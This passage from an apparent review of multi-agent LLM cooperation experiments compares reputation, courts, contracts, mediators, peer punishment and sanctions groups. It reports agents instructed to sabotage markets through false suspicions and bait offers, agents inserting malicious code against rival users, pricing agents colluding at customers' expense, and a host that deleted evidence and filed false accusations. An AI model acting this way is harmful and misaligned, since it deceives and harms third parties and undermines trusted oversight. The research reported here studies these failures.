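| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
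| Court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Punishment by other agents | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing bad trades works better than punishing them. The order of the table fits this, but the first column raises doubts about the reason, because the court and the punishments already did far worse with no cheats present. The study suggests that agents rarely used the court because filing a complaint required a fee, but a rarely used court should not reduce trade by itself. Perhaps reading about penalties made the agents warier of one another.

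Each institution had only one run, so chance may also explain some of the gaps between them. In later runs, Ng and Shen replaced the programmed cheats with agents instructed to sabotage the market. The strongest saboteurs, which spread unprovable suspicions about real trades and made bait offers, reduced the honest agents' benefit by 13.3%. The weakest raised it by 14%. If a failed attack can raise their benefit by that much, the mediator's 15% lead over the second-best institution is not reliable.

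Contracts, the best mechanism in *CoopEval*, did worse here than no institution. In *CoopEval*, agents voted once on a contract for the whole game, whereas these traders had to propose and sign a new one for each exchange. With contracts, they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market that had only messages. Contracts also had less room to help, because the agents mostly traded honestly without them. The mediator was much easier to use because delegating a trade took one action.

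The regulator produced the most equal market, with a Gini coefficient of 0.07 compared with 0.22 for the mediator. An operator that cares about how the gains are shared might reasonably prefer the regulator, despite the lower total.

### When agents have to punish each other

Punishment by other agents came last in that market. An agent could give up one unit of its own benefit to take three from a cheat, but the whole market shared the gain from better behaviour. Each agent therefore does best if another agent does the punishing, which makes punishment itself a social dilemma.

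Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents choose whether to join a group that allowed such punishments. In each of 15 rounds, each of seven agents joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to the group's common fund. The software multiplied the fund by 1.6 and shared it equally within the group. In one group, members could also spend a token to add one token to another member's total or remove three from it.

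| Players | Joined the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69% |

In a comparable human experiment, about 93% of people had joined the group with sanctions by the end. Most of the reasoning models avoided that group much more often than people did, but o3-mini at medium reasoning effort always joined it. GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model, contributed generously but joined only 59% of the time. These models are old, and o1-preview was run only once. Newer models in *CoopEval* defected whether they reasoned or not, so reasoning doesn't fully explain the results.

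The successful groups rarely punished anyone. People in the human experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, while DeepSeek-V3 and Llama agents punished about once for every 20 rewards and GPT-4o agents never punished. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how agents respond to being punished. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested small models in a similar game and found that adding punishment slightly reduced contributions. Agents that contributed more tended to be punished more, even though punishment is meant to discourage low contributions.

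### Settling without an enforcer

Some newer models have settled conflicts without any of these institutions. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents and three programming languages, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce on their own in nearly all runs. In several runs, agents apologised for sabotage and removed their malicious code. A rule written in advance could hardly have done better, because it could not have specified which of the three users should get their way.

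This is good evidence that a suitable disposition can replace enforcement in some conflicts. But in many of these truces the agents asked a human to decide, so they still depended on an authority, even if they turned to it voluntarily. An agent may also break a truce when it could profit by doing so.

Agents that settle readily can also harm people outside the group. Anthropic's pricing agents reached agreement by the third round, at their customers' expense. Anthropic does not expect better models alone to solve the problem. It notes that agents enter markets with "no reputation to lose" and no court to appeal to, and it wants developers to build systems that fill those gaps.

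### When the enforcer cheats

The regulator, mediator and court described so far were always honest because the simulation's own software ran them. Real institutions have no such guarantee. In their fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed it by dividing the ten agents among three organisations. The organisation that included Anchor hosted the platform, blocked crimes, kept the only record and judged complaints.

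While the host was honest, no crime occurred in five runs. The researchers then programmed it to let its own agents commit crimes, delete the evidence and file false accusations against the other organisations' agents. Its agents committed 71 crimes in five runs. The host rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations, penalising an innocent agent each time. When each organisation instead checked the others' actions for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions.

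Hyland-Wood and colleagues say that these outcomes also followed from the design. The design favoured the system they had built. An action went ahead only if both of the other organisations accepted it. A dishonest organisation could presumably have paralysed its rivals by rejecting all their actions, but the researchers did not test this form of cheating.

The design did not determine how the agents would react. The researchers expected the honest organisations' agents to stop complaining once their complaints had failed, or to strike back. Instead, these agents filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and made no more attempts at revenge than under the honest host. Any agent could propose a vote to remove another from the town, but none proposed removing a member of the cheating organisation.
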